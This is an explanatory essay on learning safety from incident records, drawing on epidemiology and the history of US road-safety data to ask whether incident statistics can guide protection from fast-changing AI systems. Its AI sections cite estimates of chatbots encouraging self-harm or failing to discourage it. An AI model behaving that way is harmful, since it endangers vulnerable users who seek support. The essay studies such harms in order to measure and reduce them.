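# Learning from incident data when AI risks change quickly

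## What does it mean to learn safety from incident records?

Learning safety from incident records means collecting reports of harm, working out where and to whom the harm happens, changing something, and then checking whether the harm decreases. Road agencies do this with crashes, and health departments do it with disease. Both rely on epidemiology, the study of the distribution and causes of illness and injury in a population. Surveillance, which the training text *Introduction to Epidemiology* summarizes as "information for action", is the epidemiologists' term for continuously collecting and analyzing data on harm in order to act on it.

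Learning from incident records only makes sense if harm has a pattern. If crashes happened at random, a map of last year's crashes would not help anyone decide where to put a guard rail. William Haddon, a physician who then ran the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that every known distribution of injuries is highly non-random in time, place and person. He expected statisticians to cite horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry, a famous example of events that fit the formula for pure chance. He replied that neither the cavalrymen nor the people who stood near their horses were distributed at random. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) starts its injury work from the same premise.

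### The cycle

To learn safety from incident records, researchers define what counts as a case, collect reports, divide the number of cases by exposure, compare the rates across groups, choose a countermeasure, and then repeat the cycle by measuring again. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. A countermeasure is any change to people, products, surroundings or rules meant to prevent or reduce harm.

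John Snow, a London anaesthetist, went through most of this loop during the cholera epidemic of 1854, without knowing about microorganisms. He suspected the drinking water. One water company drew from the Thames downstream of London's sewage, while another had moved its intake upstream two years earlier. Over seven weeks, 844 people died in the districts supplied only by the downstream company, and 652 died in the districts supplied by both. Almost twice as many people lived in the mixed districts, so the death rates differed more than the counts did. The rate was 5.0 per 1,000 residents in the downstream company's districts, 2.2 in the mixed districts, and 0.9 where only the upstream company operated.

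The districts might still have differed in some other way that mattered for cholera. So Snow went into the mixed districts, where households were much alike except for their water, and found out which company supplied each house where someone had died. The death rate was 4.2 per 1,000 among the downstream company's customers and 0.5 per 1,000 among the other company's customers. Efforts to control the epidemic then turned to moving the downstream company's intake.

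### What counts as a case

A case definition is the rule for what to count, so every later number depends on it. When toxic shock syndrome broke out across the United States in 1980, investigators first agreed on which symptoms made someone a case. They needed that definition to work out who was at risk. CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology* describes how they then narrowed the group at risk from menstruating women to tampon users, and then to users of one brand, which the maker withdrew.

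For machines and software, the rule for what counts as an incident has to specify whether someone must have been harmed. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or contributed to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a possible source of harm, even if nothing has happened yet. For example, a bald tyre is a hazard. If the car skids and stops a metre short of a cyclist, that is a near miss, and if it hits her, that is an incident.

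People who track harm from AI define "incident" differently. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "AI hazards", a category that can include near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, also includes "near harm" events. If a self-driving car swerves and hurts nobody, the event can therefore be an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

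It can also be unclear where one incident stops and the next begins. A car crash is fairly easy to delimit, but a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to thousands of people might be one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and includes any later lawsuits or fines in it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, they stay separate, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible, though it pushes totals upward.

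Counting harms instead of incident records can greatly change the apparent trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of the 2025 records covered whole platforms.

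### From counts to rates

Reports are always incomplete. For some diseases that doctors must report by law, a health department may hear of only 10 to 25 percent of cases, according to the CDC. Incomplete reports can still show trends if the fraction reported holds steady. If a department always hears of one case in five, its reports will double when cases double. But if doctors start reporting more diligently, reports will rise even if the number of cases stays the same.

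A rising count can also mean that more people are doing the thing that sometimes causes harm. The remedy is the incident rate, the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose people use some service a million times in one year and three million times in the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | doubles |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | triples |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 67 | falls by a third |

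The number of people harmed by a product can double even as each use becomes safer, if use more than doubles. A hospital that has to treat the injured needs to know the number of people harmed, but someone who wants to know whether the product improved needs the rate of harm per use.

For AI, usually only a count of incidents is available. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uncorrected count depends on how often a use ends in harm, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report the harm. The Stanford AI Index reports 149, 233 and 362 incidents for 2023 to 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents these totals as an acceleration of documented harm, but they have no denominator, such as the amount of AI use.

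Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply one, and their figures follow nearly the same pattern as the table above. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent.

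The two estimates behind this apparent improvement are not independent. The researchers estimated the number of harmful replies, which nobody had counted, by multiplying their estimate of conversations by the share of undesired replies. They inferred that share from figures OpenAI had published about its own models and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed similarly. The falling rate is therefore based on OpenAI's reports of its own progress, applied to the whole market. When the researchers allowed for rough errors in the inputs, they gave a weight of 58.6 percent to growing use with falling harm per use, 9.8 percent to a worsening rate, and 31.6 percent to "unclassifiable". For decision-makers, this is closer to a tentative sign of improvement than a finding.

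### Finding something to change

A rate shows how common a disease is, but epidemiologists need a comparison group to find its cause. In one hepatitis A outbreak that CDC describes, almost all the patients had eaten pastries from a particular bakery, and almost all had drunk city water. Either could have been the source. Investigators then questioned healthy people from the same population and found that nearly all of them drank city water too, but few had eaten the pastries, which pointed to the pastries as the source. Investigators could not have learned this from the patients' records alone, even if they had had many more of them.

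Investigators also need some idea of where to look for causes. The traditional guide is the epidemiological triad: a host, who can fall ill or get hurt; an agent, without which the specific harm cannot occur; and an environment that brings the two together. ("Agent" here is unrelated to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.) In malaria, the agent is a parasite, and the mosquito only carries it.

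John Gordon's *The Epidemiology of Accidents* (1949) applied this way of thinking to injuries, but Haddon thought Gordon had picked the wrong agent. Gordon compared a loose board in a house to a germ. People also fall where there are no loose boards, so the board cannot be the necessary ingredient. The psychologist James Gibson in 1961, and Haddon independently three months later, recognized that the agent is energy, which can be mechanical, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant. In a crash, the host is the person, the agent is mechanical energy, the environment is the structure that the person hits, and the car carries the energy as a mosquito carries a parasite.

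The correction widened the choice of countermeasures. A potholder, for example, protects the hand without cooling the pan. Haddon also made a table, now known as the Haddon matrix, that crosses the three factors with the phases before, during and after an injury.

It is less clear what corresponds to energy when a chatbot encourages self-harm or a cloned voice talks someone out of their savings. It could be the model, the criminal's script, or the product that a company built around the model. CDC concedes that the triad works poorly for some non-infectious diseases because of the same ambiguity, since a factor could be agent or environment. Its textbook offers an alternative in which several component causes are sufficient together, and removing any one of them blocks that route to the disease. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet ending it would prevent a great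 many cases, so prevention can begin before the theory is complete.

The second measurement comes after the action and checks whether it worked. Epidemiologists distinguish efficacy, how well a measure works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, how well it works in the field. Only new incident data can establish effectiveness, and even then a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In another of Snow's investigations in 1854, officials removed the handle of the Broad Street water pump and the outbreak ended, but that sequence alone does not prove that the outbreak would have continued with the handle in place.

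### What the method takes for granted

Learning safety from incident records depends on four assumptions: past cases resemble future ones, analysts know the exposure, reports reach those analysts, and the source of harm does not adapt to the countermeasure.

Snow could use deaths from July to plan for September because the river and the pipes stayed where they were. Chatbots change much faster. In the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of undesired replies from ChatGPT's default model at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The average for the year, about a third, did not match the rate at any point in that year. Incident categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technical classification from before the transformer, the design behind current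 language models.

Exposure data is sometimes easy to obtain. California's motor vehicle department records the miles that self-driving cars cover, so Abraham and colleagues could divide the number of incidents by miles driven. For deepfakes, meaning fabricated video or audio of real people, they had to use the number of "stars" on eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted by half every two years. A star is roughly a user's bookmark, so star counts are a very indirect measure of how many frauds are attempted.

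Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. An analyst who spots a cluster of incidents after half a year may be studying software the company has already replaced.

The assumption that hazards do not respond to safety measures is easy to overlook because so many hazards satisfy it. London's sewage did not move upstream when the water intake did, and a falling person does not try to avoid a safety net. Germs are a partial exception, since some evolve resistance to drugs. Fraudsters and hackers are a complete exception because they can see that a method has stopped working and try another. Their incident rates are also hard to calculate, since attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either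 cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Besides these four assumptions, the method requires that a society can survive the harms while it learns, because the record begins only after people have been harmed.

AI is changing in several ways that make the method harder to use. Developers replace their models within months, and attackers invent new ways to misuse them or get past their safeguards. People also use the same systems in new settings, often before anyone has studied them there. ChatGPT, for example, went from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025, and many people now bring it medical and emotional problems. Incident records grow only as harm occurs and someone reports it. Can statistics of harm still guide protection when models, attacks and uses change faster than the data accumulate?

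## How did crash data make roads safer?

For the first half of the twentieth century, people who studied car crashes mostly studied drivers, looking for careless people and "accident-prone" people who supposedly crashed repeatedly. Songer, in *History of Injury Epidemiology*, traces this focus on drivers to the factories of the period. The safety writer H. W. Heinrich pictured a factory accident as a row of dominoes in which a bad upbringing led to a reckless character, then to an unsafe act, then to an injury. Songer argues that car makers and insurers shaped this view of road crashes because they wanted to keep down the cost of selling their products.

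Crash records seemed to show that faults in cars rarely caused crashes, but investigators rarely examined the cars, as Haddon pointed out in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (1970). He thought such faults were common, because death rates were lower where authorities inspected vehicles. A Norwegian trial published in 1992 cast doubt on that inference. Researchers assigned about 204,000 cars at random to yearly inspection, a single inspection or none, and found no difference in crash rates. Haddon was still right that the records could not show whether faults in cars caused crashes.

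### Why some people survive

Hugh De Haven was the only survivor when two training aircraft collided in 1917. He spent the rest of his military service collecting the bodies of other crash victims, and kept seeing injuries that he thought engineers could have prevented. Most people at the time put survival down to luck, according to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015). De Haven later dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied head injuries in a New York hospital, and cut out newspaper reports of people who had fallen from great heights. In 1942 he published a paper on survival after falls of 50 to 150 feet, with calculations for eight falls.

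If a body falls a height *h* and comes to rest over a distance *d*, its average deceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), is roughly *h*/*d*. A 50-foot fall produces about 100 g if the body makes a six-inch dent in soft earth, and about 600 g if the dent is only an inch deep. De Haven concluded that people can briefly withstand about 200 g if the force acts across the body rather than along its length.

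The same calculation works for cars. Hitting a wall at 50 km/h is equivalent to falling about 10 metres. An occupant who slows down with the car, over about 60 centimetres of crumpling metal and stretching belt, decelerates at about 16 g. If the occupant's head keeps moving and then stops from the same speed within 2 centimetres against a hard dashboard, it decelerates at about 500 g.

De Haven's eight people from newspaper clippings could show that a force was survivable, because one survivor is enough to prove that, though they were far too poor a sample for estimating how often people survive falls. He still needed to know which parts of vehicles were hurting people, which took many cases. As late as 1941, New York's chief medical examiner objected that no two humans were alike, so nobody could generalize about injuries. From 1942, De Haven's group at Cornell University collected crash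 reports on a standard form and coded them for analysis. The group's innovations included padded dashboards and better harnesses. Haddon later concluded from De Haven's work that most vehicle occupants who died in crashes would have lived if their vehicles had packaged them properly.

### The Haddon matrix

Gordon noticed that injuries, like infections, come in local outbreaks and vary with the seasons, and Gibson identified energy as the agent of injury. Haddon combined these ideas. By the time of *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968), he was dividing injuries into phases that road-safety specialists call precrash, crash and postcrash.

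Haddon estimated the risk of injury over a car's lifetime instead of per trip, in response to people who objected that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. A crash is rare on any one trip, but a car makes thousands of trips. From survey figures of more than four million injured Americans a year, he estimated that at least one car in five would injure someone inside it before it was scrapped, and that about one vehicle in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian.

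An invented crash shows how the matrix works. A 68-year-old man drives home at one in the morning after a long shift and several beers. He drifts off an unlit rural bend and hits a utility pole. The table sorts what contributed to his injuries, using the categories in *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a one-page guide from Iowa's transportation department.

| | Person | Vehicle | Physical surroundings | Social surroundings |
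|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Tired and drunk | Worn tyres, no stability control | Unlit bend, no rumble strip | Police seldom test for alcohol |
| During | No seat belt | Rigid steering column | Solid pole beside the road | No law requiring belts |
| After | Age makes recovery harder | Leaking fuel tank, no automatic distress call | Trauma hospital 90 minutes away | Ambulance crew has little training |

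A police officer would probably write down "alcohol", which is correct but fills only half of one of the table's twelve cells. The top row covers everything that made the crash more likely, from the driver's tiredness to the drinking habits his neighbours tolerate. The middle row covers what affects how hard the blow is once the crash happens. A belt would slow him down with the car, a collapsible steering column would yield under his chest, and a pole that breaks at its base would take away less of the car's speed. A belt law belongs in the same row because it makes him more likely to buckle up.

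The bottom row covers whether an injured person survives. Emergency care needed much improvement in the 1960s. Haddon cited a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 38 percent had no agency controlling the establishment of ambulance services, and fewer than 60 percent specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance should carry.

Haddon meant planners to fill in the cells several times, first with the money they already spend, then with what they know about each measure, and then with what they still need to find out. But Murray, Watson and colleagues report in *Applying the Haddon Matrix in the context of work-related road safety* that other researchers have questioned the matrix's value for prediction and pointed out that measures introduced together are hard to evaluate. The matrix can also keep growing as factors are added. Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues (2019),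 in *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion*, extracted 467 factors from 57 articles and reduced them to 76. More than half of the 76 concerned the time before the crash, so De Haven's question still gets less attention than the older question of what causes crashes.

### Ten ways to deal with energy

Haddon also drew up a list of ten strategies, which he found more satisfactory than the matrix in many respects. He started it in 1962, published it for injuries in 1970 and had extended it to all environmental hazards by 1980. The strategies follow the energy from its source to the victim.

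- **Have less of it.** People can avoid creating the hazard at all (1), for example by not making a dangerous product, or create less of it (2), as a lower speed limit does.
- **Control its release.** They can prevent the release (3), as bolts in a mine roof do, or slow it and spread it out (4), which is what brakes are for.
- **Keep it away from people.** They can separate the two in space or time (5) with a footbridge or a pedestrian signal, or put a barrier between them (6), such as a guard rail.
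- **Soften the contact.** They can change the hazard itself (7), as with breakaway roadside poles, or make the potential victim more resistant (8), for instance by treating haemophilia or brittle bones.
- **Limit the damage.** They can start countering the harm at once (9) by cutting the man out of his car, and then repair and rehabilitate (10).

The list is useful because a good countermeasure need not address the cause that investigators find most striking. Haddon's example was pasteurization, which protects milk drinkers even if nobody knows which germ was in the milk. Similarly, a guard rail works whether the driver was drunk, sleepy or swerving to miss a deer. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, particularly value strategy 1, because people forget that they could decline to make certain products, such as all-terrain vehicles and some handguns.

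Haddon preferred "passive" measures, which protect people without their having to do anything, to "active" ones such as seat belts, which people have to use every time. Public health agencies had long found that measures worked better when they did not need the public's continued cooperation. The rule is sensible, but the record of seat belts did not fit it well.

### A census of deaths and a sample of crashes

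The two US safety laws of 1966 created a federal programme, which Haddon was the first to run. Its early standards for the states covered record systems as well as ambulances and driver licensing. The programme grew into the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has two main kinds of crash data for answering different questions.

Since 1975, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) has recorded every crash on a US public road in which someone died within 30 days. Analysts in each state combine the police report with death certificates, licence and registration files, and other records. They code the time and place, the vehicles, the people, where each person sat, the reported belt use and any alcohol tests. Because the count is complete, researchers can study small groups, such as motorcyclists over 60 in one state, over decades.

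FARS includes only crashes in which someone died, so it cannot directly give the chance of dying in a crash. NHTSA estimates that chance from samples of crashes. One programme codes tens of thousands of police reports a year, covering crashes of all severities. Another sends trained investigators to a few thousand crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They measure how far the vehicle was crushed, estimate from this how abruptly it changed speed, interview the occupants and read the medical records. They can then tell, for example, that a knee struck the lower dashboard and roughly how severe the impact was. Because each sampled crash represents many others, estimates for rare types of crash are unreliable.

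Neither source includes trips without a crash. Exposure comes from separate estimates of miles driven, which do not show how many of those miles people drove wearing seat belts.

### Testing the seat belt

An analyst can't tell from FARS whether seat belts save lives just by comparing how many belted and unbelted drivers died. The analyst would also need to know how many of each were on the road. Even then, the comparison would be unfair, because people who wear seat belts also tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes.

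Leonard Evans, a physicist at General Motors, published a way around both problems in 1986, which he called double-pair comparison. The analyst looks only at cars with a driver and a front-seat passenger, and uses the passenger as a gauge of how bad the crash was. The figures here are invented:

| Front seats | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver belted, passenger unbelted | 330 | 500 | 0.66 |
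| Both unbelted | 5,500 | 5,000 | 1.10 |

If both people in a car died, that crash adds one to each column. In the second row, drivers died slightly more often than the passengers beside them, so the driver's seat was a little more dangerous. In the first row, belted drivers died much less often than their unbelted passengers. Dividing the first row's ratio of driver to passenger deaths, 0.66, by the second row's, 1.10, gives 0.60. A belted driver therefore had 60 percent of an unbelted driver's risk of dying, so belts prevented 40 percent of the driver deaths that would have occurred without them.

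Let *k* be an unbelted driver's risk of death relative to an unbelted passenger's in the same crash, and let *R* be the factor by which a belt changes the driver's risk. The ratios in the two rows are *kR* and *k*, so dividing the first by the second gives *R*. The calculation does not use the number of safe trips or the number of crashes that everyone survived. It also works if belted drivers have milder crashes, as long as *k* and *R* are about the same in mild crashes as in severe ones, which is the main assumption and is only approximately true.

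Evans applied the method to FARS and estimated that seat belts were about 41 percent effective, plus or minus roughly 4 points. Haddon had quoted Swedish research with reductions "as high as 80 per cent". He had also passed on a preliminary estimate that energy-absorbing steering assemblies cut drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 percent, while NHTSA's later evaluation found about 12 percent fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes. The outcomes measured are not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Both devices worked, but the early estimates, made before there were enough crashes to check them, were much too high.

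Double-pair comparison can also mislead, because the police often have to ask survivors whether they were wearing a belt. In 1984, states began to fine people for not wearing one, which gave unbelted survivors a reason to lie. If an unbelted driver survives a crash that kills his unbelted passenger, and says he was belted, the analyst puts the passenger's death in the first row instead of the second. The first ratio then falls, and the belt looks more effective than it is. NHTSA's analysts found that their estimates jumped after the laws came in, and they had to correct for the false reports.

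### Adding up the lives saved

NHTSA began evaluating its vehicle standards in 1975. Its statistician Charles Kahane combined the results in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (2015). He started from the number of people who died and worked backwards. If a device prevents 40 percent of deaths, and 60 people who had it died, then 100 would have died without it, so it saved 40. Kahane then removed the next device in the same way, until he had an estimate of how many people would have died in cars with no modern safety equipment. NHTSA calls actual deaths divided by this estimate the "vehicular risk index".

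Kahane found 31 types of vehicle technology that reduce deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). These technologies saved an estimated 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The last few digits of that total are not meaningful, because it comes from a model that multiplies dozens of estimates together, and the census used in the model did not exist for the first 15 of those years.

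Seat belts are credited with saving more than 330,000 of those lives, over half the total. Belts are an active measure, the kind Haddon ranked lower. Murray and colleagues mention critics who think the preference for passive protection may have delayed belt laws while its supporters campaigned for airbags. The Australian state of Victoria made belts compulsory in 1970, and the first American state followed in 1984. Songer calls it short-sighted to accept only passive strategies, and the seat belt figures give his view some support.

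The total also can't be credited entirely to regulation, because Kahane counted lives saved by technologies whether or not a rule had forced anyone to install them. Three of the four big American car makers introduced energy-absorbing steering assemblies in autumn 1966, and better windshields had arrived a year earlier, but the federal requirements for both applied only from January 1968. NHTSA's more recent *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards themselves with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, a different period from Kahane's. It accompanied new research that includes a report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), who also examined what the standards cost. In all of this work the agency was assessing its own rules, but its crash data are public, so outsiders can at least redo the calculations.

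### Do drivers use up the safety?

A deeper problem is that the model takes the crashes as given and estimates who would have died in them without the equipment. If people drive faster because the equipment makes them feel safer, some of those crashes would not have happened in a car without it, and analyzing who survived a crash cannot detect this.

The economist Sam Peltzman made this objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. Peltzman replied that drivers also want other things, such as arriving early, so they may take a little more risk when a crash is less likely to kill them. He fitted a statistical model to death rates before regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, and used it to project death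 rates for the years after 1966. Actual rates were close to the projection, and he concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the devices' benefit. His national data over time also suggested that regulation had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths, although his comparison between states did not.

Peltzman's projection depended heavily on the factors he put into it, and several of them had risen and fallen together for years, which made their effects hard to separate. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher who had worked with Haddon, also complained that Peltzman had included vehicles the rules did not cover. In 1981 Robertson used the new fatality census to compare regulated cars with older ones directly. He estimated that there were about 37,000 fewer deaths over the four years from 1975 to 1978. He found no matching rise in deaths among pedestrians and other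 people outside the cars, as there should have been if drivers of safer cars were driving faster.

In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated the effects of seat belt laws, which US states had adopted in different years. Belt use rose and deaths fell, and they found no significant evidence of riskier driving. Deaths fell less than NHTSA's figures implied, possibly because people who buckle up only when the law requires it are not typical.

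Drivers do sometimes respond to safety equipment by taking more risks. In a trial in Munich, taxi drivers with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as colleagues without them, and observers saw them drive more aggressively. Antilock brakes may have this effect because drivers can feel the better braking on every trip, whereas they don't notice a collapsible steering column until they crash. Peltzman's mechanism is plausible for equipment that changes how driving feels, but the evidence is against his claim that riskier driving cancelled out all the benefits of the equipment he was writing about.

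### How much of the fall do these measures explain?

The US road death rate fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, while the distance driven grew tenfold. Songer gives injury control "a large part" of the credit. That is harder to accept as it stands, because most of the fall in the rate came before federal vehicle standards and FARS existed. The rate was already down to about 5.5 by 1966, the year of the safety laws.

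The decline in the death rate had stalled, however, and the rate rose in the early 1960s before beginning its long fall to about 1.1 in 2014. A rough calculation can separate the effect of vehicle technologies from other causes of that fall. Between 1960 and 2012 the rate fell from about 5.1 to 1.1, or about 22 percent of its starting level. Kahane estimated that vehicle technologies saved about 27,600 people in 2012, when roughly 22,000 occupants of cars and light trucks died. The technologies had therefore cut occupant deaths to about 44 percent of what they would have been. Since 0.44 times 0.5 is 0.22, everything else together must have halved the rate as well. The figures do not cover exactly the same people, because the overall rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude.

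Several other factors also affect the number of road deaths. Better emergency care saves people who would once have died in the same crash, so a fall in deaths can look like the result of safer driving. Robert Noland compared all 50 states over 14 years in *Traffic fatalities and injuries* (2003), and credited medical progress, belt use, less drinking and an ageing population with much of the decline. He did not find that wider lanes and similar road improvements had reduced deaths. This surprising result concerns road building in general, not guard rails or breakaway poles at places with a bad crash record.

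Urbanization lowers the average number of deaths per mile driven without making any road safer. The rate is higher on rural roads, where people drive faster and hospitals are further away. Suppose it is 2 on rural roads and 1 on urban roads. If the rural share of driving drops from 50 to 30 percent and both rates stay the same, the average falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

Some of these changes owed nothing to crash data, but drink-driving and belt laws drew on it, so the data may have achieved more than the vehicle half. Evans calculated that between 1979 and 2002 road deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States, 46 percent in Britain, and about 50 percent in Canada and Australia, although people in all four countries drove broadly similar cars. He blamed an American fixation on the vehicle at the expense of belt use, speed and alcohol. His figures are counts rather than rates and cannot prove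 that explanation, but they suggest that a larger US decline was possible with the knowledge of the time.

The US death rate has not fallen steadily since. It rose to almost 1.4 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021, then fell to 1.26 in 2023 and, by NHTSA's early estimate, to 1.20 in 2024. Pedestrian deaths account for a large part of the setback, rising from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Haddon complained in his 1970 paper that designers were not preparing the fronts of cars for the people they would hit, but NHTSA did not propose a standard for protecting pedestrians' heads from car fronts until 2024.

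## How long does it take to get from a known hazard to protection?

Nearly half of the 613,501 lives that Kahane estimates were saved date from the last ten years of the period covered. An earlier study using the same methods estimated 328,551 up to 2002, and the estimate for 1960 alone was 115. De Haven's group had been recommending better harnesses and padded dashboards since before 1960, so much of the benefit came decades after the hazards and remedies were known.

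The delay has five stages:

- **Recognition** ends when someone works out what is hurting people.
- **Adequate evidence** means enough to persuade a reasonable official or manager that a particular countermeasure works.
- **Decision** ends with a binding rule or a firm commitment by the companies.
- **Installation** ends when every new product has the countermeasure.
- **Replacement** ends when the old products without it have mostly gone.

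Incident data can help people recognize a hazard and gather evidence faster. They help with a decision only if the people blocking it are waiting for data, and they don't speed up the replacement of old cars. The stages overlap, and decisions can be reversed.

Recognition can be slow even when the deaths are obvious. Songer dates the first pedestrian killed by a car to 1896 and the first driver killed in a crash to 1898, but Congress did not regulate the design of cars until 1966.

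### The seat belt: installed but not worn

De Haven and a colleague, Roger Griswold, patented a belt with lap and shoulder straps in 1955. Nils Bohlin of Volvo applied for a patent on a better one in 1958. Its straps formed a V with the point low beside the seat, so the belt held the pelvis and ribcage and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo put it in cars for the Nordic market in 1959 and for the United States in 1963. Volvo Cars claims that it opened the patent to other makers immediately, but Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place that decision around 1963.

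Strong field evidence came in 1967, when Bohlin analysed 28,000 crashes. According to The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*, he found that unbelted people died at all speeds, while nobody wearing a belt died in a crash below 60 mph. Bohlin was assessing his employer Volvo's product, and Evans later estimated a much smaller effect, 41 percent fewer deaths, but this was still good evidence. In the same year, the US Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars. Many of the first shoulder straps were separate pieces that people rarely fastened, and American cars generally didn't get one-piece three-point belts until the 1974 model year.

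The longest delay came between installing seat belts and getting people to wear them. Only about one in seven Americans wore a belt in the early 1980s, and use reached 86 percent in 2012. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 lives in 2015 and would have saved another 2,804 if everyone had worn one. The five stages leave out this delay because an unused belt still counts as installed, so a countermeasure that needs the user's cooperation has a sixth stage, in which people start using it.

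More crash data would probably not have shortened the delay much. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing seat belts compulsory 14 years before any American state did, even though Americans could read the same research.

### The air bag: twenty years of decisions

Because so few people wore belts, US officials turned to "passive restraints", the automatic kind of protection that Haddon preferred. Two devices qualified: the air bag, and an automatic belt attached to the door. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. The main turns were these:

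| Year | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes it |
| 1972 | The department sets August 1975 as the start for full protection in front seats |
| 1974 | Congress bans the interim alternative, an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the occupants buckled up |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary Coleman suspends the requirement |
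| 1977 | His successor, Adams, reimposes it for model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | NHTSA withdraws it under a new administration |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects NHTSA's explanation |
| 1984 | The department issues a new requirement |

Coleman thought passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. Adams cancelled it within months because he considered it unnecessary. NHTSA estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

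In 1981 NHTSA still thought the technology worked. But it had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have air bags, and carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of those belts and leave them off permanently, so the agency doubted that a requirement costing about $1 billion would do much for safety.

State Farm, an insurer, sued. The appeals court held that NHTSA could not rely on its uncertainty about belt use unless it had a good reason for not seeking more evidence. It also faulted the agency for ignoring an obvious alternative, requiring air bags. The Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. Justice White wrote that an agency revoking a safety rule must give a reasoned analysis for the change. The Court left NHTSA free to reconsider or amend the standard and did not order anyone to install air bags.

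The new rule took effect in phases over four years from September 1986, as the Justice Department noted in a later brief. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws in time, so car makers lobbied for such laws. The fight over air bags therefore helped increase seat belt use. All new cars had to have some passive restraint from autumn 1989, twenty years after the first proposal. Congress made air bags themselves compulsory in cars only from autumn 1997.

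The decision took longest here. More data might have helped in 1981, when the dispute was partly about whether people would leave automatic belts attached. A large trial could have tested that. Coleman's demonstration might also have revealed a danger that became clear in the 1990s, when air bags killed children sitting too close to them. But he had proposed it mainly to win over the public, and it would have postponed the requirement for everyone else.

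The forecasts also proved too high. NHTSA estimated that frontal air bags saved 2,573 people in 2015, compared with the 12,000 it had once expected passive restraints to save. Most people were wearing seat belts by then, which left fewer deaths for air bags to prevent.

### Stability control: quick evidence, slow fleet

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to spin, a computer brakes a single wheel to correct it. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) dates the system's introduction to model year 1995, while NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) dates its arrival in American luxury cars to 1997.

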